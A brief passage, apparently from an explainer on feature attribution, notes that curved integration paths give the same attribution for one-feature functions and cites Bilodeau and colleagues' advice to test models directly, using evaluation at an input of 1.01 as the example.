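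A curved path does not help with the three functions in the table, because a one-feature function gets the same attribution along every path from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. At an input of 1.01, the three functions output 1.01, 0.99 and 1, so one extra evaluation of each function answers both questions.
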